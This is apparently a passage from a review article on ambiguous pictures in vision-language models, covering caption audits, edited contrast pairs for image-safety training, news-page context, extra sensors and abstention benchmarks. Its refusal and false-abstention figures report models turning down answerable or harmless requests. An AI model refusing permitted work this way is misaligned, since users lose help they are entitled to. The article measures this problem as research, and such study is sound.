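| Qwen3-VL, about 12 words long | 6.4 | 1.4% | 2.8% |

The first two rows come from the same captioning model, so the difference is due to the instructions. Oh and colleagues told the model to start with the main subject and then describe the scene and the camera's framing, in the order a person might use when asking for a picture. This added about four claims. It also raised the average number of unsupported claims, as judged by Gemma, from about 0.5 to 1 per caption.

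People agreed with each model's verdict on about 85% of a sample of 43 claims. In 111 judgements about the team's own captions, they never called a claim false but were uncertain 20% of the time.

The audit covers eight kinds of claim, including objects, positions and numbers. It does not cover absence or time, although Kamath and colleagues found that captions rarely express either. Oh and colleagues note that their method scores only what a caption states, so a caption could do well in the audit without mentioning the edge of the television.

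Their captions took about 12,700 hours on H200 GPUs, at roughly 39,000 captions per GPU-hour. Recaptioning took much more GPU time for MONET, about 138,000 hours for 104 million pictures, which was 79% of its total. Aubin and colleagues used four captioning models and some slower GPUs.

A caption can also be too long for the text encoder. CLIP's original encoder accepts at most 77 tokens, and more than 99.8% of Oh and colleagues' captions are longer. If the deciding detail comes near the end of such a caption, it never reaches the encoder.

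### What a captioner cannot recover

A captioner that sees only the picture cannot add information about the event that the picture doesn't contain. Information theory states this precisely. If E is the event, X the picture and Z a caption produced from the picture alone, then

H(E | X, Z) = H(E | X)

The new caption leaves the uncertainty about the event unchanged. In the earlier example, where 30% of the white plumes are smoke, the uncertainty stays at 0.88 bits even if the caption spends a thousand words on their colour and shape.

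Recaptioning can even make such data worse. Suppose some of the original alt texts correctly said "smoke". A captioner that always writes its most likely answer would caption every plume "steam", so 30% of the new captions would be false, and a model trained on them would learn to predict "steam" with certainty.

The audit would probably miss this mistake. Its two checking models receive the same image as the captioner, so they would count "steam rises from a chimney" as supported. Better instructions for human annotators have the same limit.

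A captioner can sometimes recognise a famous photograph and name its event. The picture is then enough to identify the event, because no other well-known photograph looks like it. Most web pictures aren't famous enough for this to work.

### Pairs that differ in one detail

Contrast pairs make the deciding detail the only useful clue. In the earlier example with house fires and televisions, the background matched the label 95% of the time, so an ideal classifier relied on it. If every indoor fire is paired with an image of the same room that has the other label, the background matches the label only half the time. Its log-odds are ln(0.5 / 0.5) = 0, so the classifier has to use the edge of the screen.

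Such pairs are hard to find, so *SafetyPairs* describes how to make them by editing:

1. Start with an unsafe picture, a written safety policy and an explanation of why the picture violates it.
2. Have GPT-4o write an instruction for the smallest edit that would make the picture safe, such as removing a weapon.
3. Have an image-editing model carry out the instruction.
4. Have GPT-4o answer about five yes-or-no questions on what should have changed and what should have stayed the same.
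5. Have people check the pictures that pass.

About 72% of the edits failed the questions, and people rejected 23% of the rest, so roughly one edit in five was usable. The whole process took about three days on four GPUs and produced 1,510 pairs.

The pairs are a difficult test. None of the eight models in the main comparison classified more than 73.0% of the pictures correctly, although they had the policy's definition of unsafe. Their accuracy was usually a few points lower on the pairs than on LlavaGuard, the collection that supplied the unsafe pictures.

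Whether a picture is safe can also depend on the question that comes with it. *ContraSafe-VL* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks how to configure "these attachments" to shoot a group of people from a long distance. The question would be harmless with a picture of camera lenses, but not with a picture of rifle parts. The collection has 10,115 pairs with the same question but different pictures, one safe and one unsafe, and another 32,871 single examples.

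The team trained models in two ways at once. One part of the training teaches a model to prefer the better of two replies to the same question and picture. The other part keeps the reply y and the question q fixed and compares the right picture m with its contrasting picture m′:

L = −ln σ(β [r(y; m, q) − r(y; m′, q)])

r measures how much more likely the model has become to write the reply, β is a constant that sets the strength of the effect, and σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the reply becomes more likely with the right picture than with the other one. A model that ignores the picture gives the same r for both pictures, so it can't lower this loss.

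The safety score in the table is the share of replies to unsafe requests that an automatic judge rated harmless, averaged over eight benchmarks. All the trained models learned from 20,000 ContraSafe-VL examples before the final stage.

| Model | Untrained | Best of four other datasets | ContraSafe-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 71.5% | 95.5% | 96.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 80.8% | 96.1% | 96.9% |
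| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92.0% | 95.3% | 96.4% |

The advantage over the best alternative is only about one point. A high score also isn't enough, because a model that refused every request would score 100%. Qwen2-VL refused 4.1% of harmless requests after training on 1,000 examples, 8.9% after training on 20,000, and 6.3% after training on the full dataset.

A further experiment gives better evidence that the pairs themselves help. When the team removed them, or replaced each contrasting picture with a crop of the same picture, Qwen2-VL's balance between safety and refusals got worse. The method lowered general ability only slightly, with Qwen3-VL's average on three ordinary benchmarks falling from 66.3% to 65.7%.

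These results depend heavily on automatic judges. One of the three models that decided which examples in the dataset were unsafe also scored the trained models' replies, and another identified refusals. If those judges misread certain pictures, the trained models could learn the same mistakes, and the test would count them as correct.

### From edited pictures to real scenes

An edited picture can differ from its original in unintended ways. *SafetyPairs* edits unsafe pictures into safe ones but not the reverse, so a model could learn a new shortcut, treating slightly unnatural textures as a sign of safety. Wu and colleagues avoid much of this problem by editing in both directions, so that edited pictures appear with both labels.

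*SafetyPairs* includes a limited test on unedited pictures. The team trained simple classifiers on the embeddings of CLIP, DINOv2 and two other encoders, using between 2 and 32 examples of each class. Adding the edited safe partners to the training data improved the classifiers' performance on LlavaGuard pictures they had not trained on. The classifiers therefore learned something from the edited pictures that carried over to unedited ones, although they also had more examples to learn from. The test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures, so the test doesn't show how the classifiers would perform with a new camera or location.

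In other studies, training on generated pictures helped Chakraborty and colleagues' laboratory models in a very small test on real photographs, but with SpuriVerse it lowered accuracy on ordinary questions.

Editing also cannot produce useful pairs for context-dependent ambiguity. If a house fire and a television look the same at thumbnail size, a pair of thumbnails shows the same picture twice with opposite labels, and a model can only learn from it to be uncertain.

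### Keeping the page with the picture

The easiest source of context for context-dependent pictures is often the web page, which the crawler has already read. Storing 2 kilobytes of text, or about 300 words, for each of LAION-5B's 5.85 billion pairs would take about 12 terabytes, compared with about 290 terabytes for the pictures at 50 kilobytes each. The extra text would be a larger burden in training than in storage, because a model has to process much more text for every picture.

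Researchers have used news articles this way for years. *Good News, Everyone! Context driven entity-aware captioning for news images* (Biten, Gomez and colleagues, 2019) presents a captioning model that uses the article as well as the photograph. *Focus! Relevant and Sufficient Context Selection for News Image Captioning* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports that selecting better passages from the article significantly improved the captions.

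In *Beyond Vision*, Nguyen, Dao and colleagues (2025) note that a photograph of officials at a conference table could show peace negotiations, an economic summit or a crisis meeting. They worked with about 203,000 articles and 415,000 pictures from CNN and *The Guardian*, and they report scores for three existing models that captioned photographs from this collection with and without the article. The scores measure how closely the wording matches captions written by people.

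| Model | Picture only | Picture and article |
|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM | 0.004 | 0.017 |
| Qwen | 0.028 | 0.057 |
| Gemma | 0.011 | 0.018 |

Including the article improved every score, but all of them remained low. The scores also compare wording, which is an imperfect measure of whether a caption names the right event, because a model can raise its score by copying names from the article without connecting them to the picture.

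Nguyen and colleagues also built a system for photographs that arrive without an article. It searches an archive for the same photograph, compares small visual features to confirm the match, and uses the article found with it. The correct result came first in 94.5% of the final test cases. The method suits reused news photographs, but a new photograph might match a look-alike and receive the wrong article. The team warns that the language model may add details that appear in neither the picture nor the article.

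Some large models already train on *interleaved* data, which keeps a document's pictures and text in their original order. According to *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3-VL was trained on both recaptioned pairs and interleaved web pages and books. Its developers removed passages that matched the pictures poorly. This keeps out advertisements and menus but could also remove a sentence such as "the fire started in the kitchen", because a photograph of the street doesn't show the kitchen.

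It is hard to tell how much interleaved data helps. *What do vision-language models see in the context?* (2025) gave models example pictures with captions, then asked for a new caption. Models trained on interleaved data improved consistently with more examples and appeared to use them better than models trained on image-text pairs. But the models also differ in other ways, and copying the style of example captions is a different skill from using an article to identify an event.

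A fairer comparison would use the same pages for both kinds of training. *Exploring a Unified Vision-Centric Contrastive Alternatives on Multi-Modal Web Documents* (2025) uses this design on 5 million documents containing 17 million pictures. One set of models trains on passages that mix text and pictures, and another trains on image-text pairs from the same passages, matched by CLIP similarity. Testing such models on look-alike pairs would measure how much the rest of the page contributes.

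The date, the place and a *provenance record* (a history of how a file was made and edited) can show that a photograph of earthquake damage is ten years old or that an image generator produced it. They often can't show what the camera was pointed at. A photograph of a television fire or of actors at a staged accident can have a genuine provenance record.

Page context can also train a model to guess details that a picture doesn't show. If a model trains on photographs captioned "house fire", but the word "house" came from an article that the model never receives, it learns to name an event that it can't identify from the pixels. When the model is later used with a home camera, there is no article to supply the missing detail. Training should therefore either include the page text as an input or use it to label a picture only when the picture itself contains the answer.

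### More frames, heat and depth

A deployed camera system can often collect the missing evidence. In AI4Fire, a reference frame helped the models find more smoke but also led to some extra false alarms. In LIBERO-Plus, a wrist camera helped a robot model when its main camera had moved.

More footage helps only if a model can use it. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) contains simulated videos of falling, rolling and colliding objects. Some come in two versions, one that shows the outcome and one that stops just before it. Even when the videos showed everything needed to answer the questions, the best of 16 models answered only 72% correctly.

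A heat sensor can distinguish a burning room from a television showing flames, because the television is much cooler. But other objects can produce readings similar to a fire's. An electric fireplace may contain a heater, a barbecue is as hot as a small fire, and polished metal reflects heat from elsewhere. Ordinary window glass also blocks most of the infrared light that thermal cameras detect, so a camera on the street would measure the temperature of the pane, not the flames behind it.

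Depth sensors distinguish a person from a poster but not from a mannequin, which has the same shape. Laser scanners may detect a cloud of steam as an object in the road. A second viewpoint doesn't help when both cameras capture the same fog.

How much a second sensor helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose a camera catches 95% of fires and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless clips, while a heat sensor responds to 95% of fires and 5% of harmless scenes. If the system sounds an alarm only when both respond, and their errors are independent, it catches about 90% of fires and raises a false alarm on 0.05% of harmless clips. At one fire per 100,000 clips, the system raises about 55 false alarms for each fire it catches, compared with about 1,050 for the camera alone.

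The two sensors' errors may not be independent, because many things that look like fire are also warm. If the heat sensor responded to 60% of the harmless scenes that set off the camera, the system would raise about 665 false alarms per fire caught. Testing each sensor separately would not reveal this overlap, so they have to be tested together on barbecues, brake lights and other scenes that might set off both.

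### Letting a model abstain or ask

When neither the picture nor any available context settles the event, the right answer is "I don't know", but models seldom give it without prompting. *TRAPSBench* has 1,404 pairs of questions, one answerable and one not. In half of the pairs, the video doesn't show the outcome because a wall hides it or the recording stops too early. In the other half, the question itself is impossible to answer, for example because it asks about a ball of a colour that isn't there.

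Pramono and colleagues score a model with

score = accuracy × max(0, correct abstentions − false abstentions)

Accuracy is the share of answerable questions that the model gets right, and the two abstention rates are the shares of unanswerable and answerable questions on which it abstains. A model that always or never abstains scores zero. The best score was 0.292 with ordinary instructions and 0.568 when the team told the models to answer "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient. The table gives the abstention rates of five models with and without that instruction.

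| Model | Correct abstentions | False abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% → 83% | 1.5% → 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% → 78% | 1.5% → 4.3% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 18% → 64% | 0.7% → 1.7% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 28% → 39% | 1.1% → 8.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 43% → 76% | 2.8% → 25.6% |

The instruction takes almost no effort to add and worked well for the larger models, but Gemma 4 E4B also refused a quarter of the questions it could have answered. The figures without the instruction overstate how well the models would do in practice, because they typically noticed impossible questions about four times as often as missing visual evidence, which is the more relevant problem in use.

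The models often contained information that their answers did not reflect. A simple classifier using one model's internal activations could separate answerable from unanswerable cases. At its best, it ranked them correctly in 91% of comparisons, even on kinds of scene it had not trained on. Adjusting the activations in a single layer could also make the model abstain more or less often.

*Looking Beyond the One* reports a similar pattern when a question about a picture has several valid answers. Models usually gave one answer, although their activations contained signs of the ambiguity. Asking the models for several answers when those signs appeared recovered some of the valid answers they had left out.

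Another approach estimates uncertainty from a model's answers. The usual method asks the same question several times, with some randomness, and checks whether the answers differ in meaning. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Semantic Entropy*, found that this can fail on ambiguous pictures because a model may confidently repeat the same wrong answer. They therefore change the picture slightly:

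1. The model answers once in the normal way.
2. Software makes ten copies of the picture and adds a little random noise to each.
3. The model answers the same question about every copy.
4. A language model groups answers with the same meaning and picks a typical answer from each group.

The uncertainty is

U = Σ wⱼ wₖ d(pⱼ, pₖ)

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different groups, where w is a group's share of the answers, p is its typical answer, and d is the difference in meaning between two typical answers. If all ten answers are "house fire", U is 0. If six are "house fire" and four are "fire on a television", and the difference in meaning is 0.8, U is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 0.38. A system could answer when U is low and ask for help when it is high.

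Ta and colleagues measured how often a wrong answer received a higher uncertainty score than a right one, where 50% is chance. On pictures designed to contradict what a model expects, the figure for Qwen2.5-VL rose from 53.5% with repeated questions to 65.0% with their method. The figure for Gemma 3 barely rose, from 66.0% to 66.5%. On another set of misleading pictures, it rose by about 10 points for Qwen2.5-VL and 8 for Gemma 3.

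On everyday photographs, adding noise over the whole picture raised the figure for Qwen2.5-VL from 71.1% to 78.3%. Noise placed only outside the objects named in the question and answer still raised it to 75.2%. More than half of the gain therefore seems to come from finding answers that are unstable in general, rather than from testing the deciding detail.

These pictures also have correct answers, so most of the ambiguity is subtle. Adding noise can't reveal a television frame that the camera never recorded. If a model has learned to label every such picture a house fire, it may output that label ten times in a row, which gives an uncertainty of zero.

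The method needs eleven answers instead of one, and its results depend on how well another model groups them. Shi, Yue and colleagues criticise a simpler measure, discrete semantic entropy, because its scores mainly reflect the number of groups. Measuring how much the groups differ in meaning addresses part of that objection. Probabilistic embeddings such as ProLIP's don't need repeated answers, but they measure vagueness rather than whether a particular answer is wrong.

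Abstaining is useful only if the system can then do something better than guess. A car can slow down, and a robot can move its camera. A home camera can send the clip to its owner, but unnecessary questions add up. Suppose a camera records 100 clips a day, one of which is impossible to determine, and its model abstains as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro did with the extra instruction. The owner would receive about five questions a day, four of them about clips the model could have judged.
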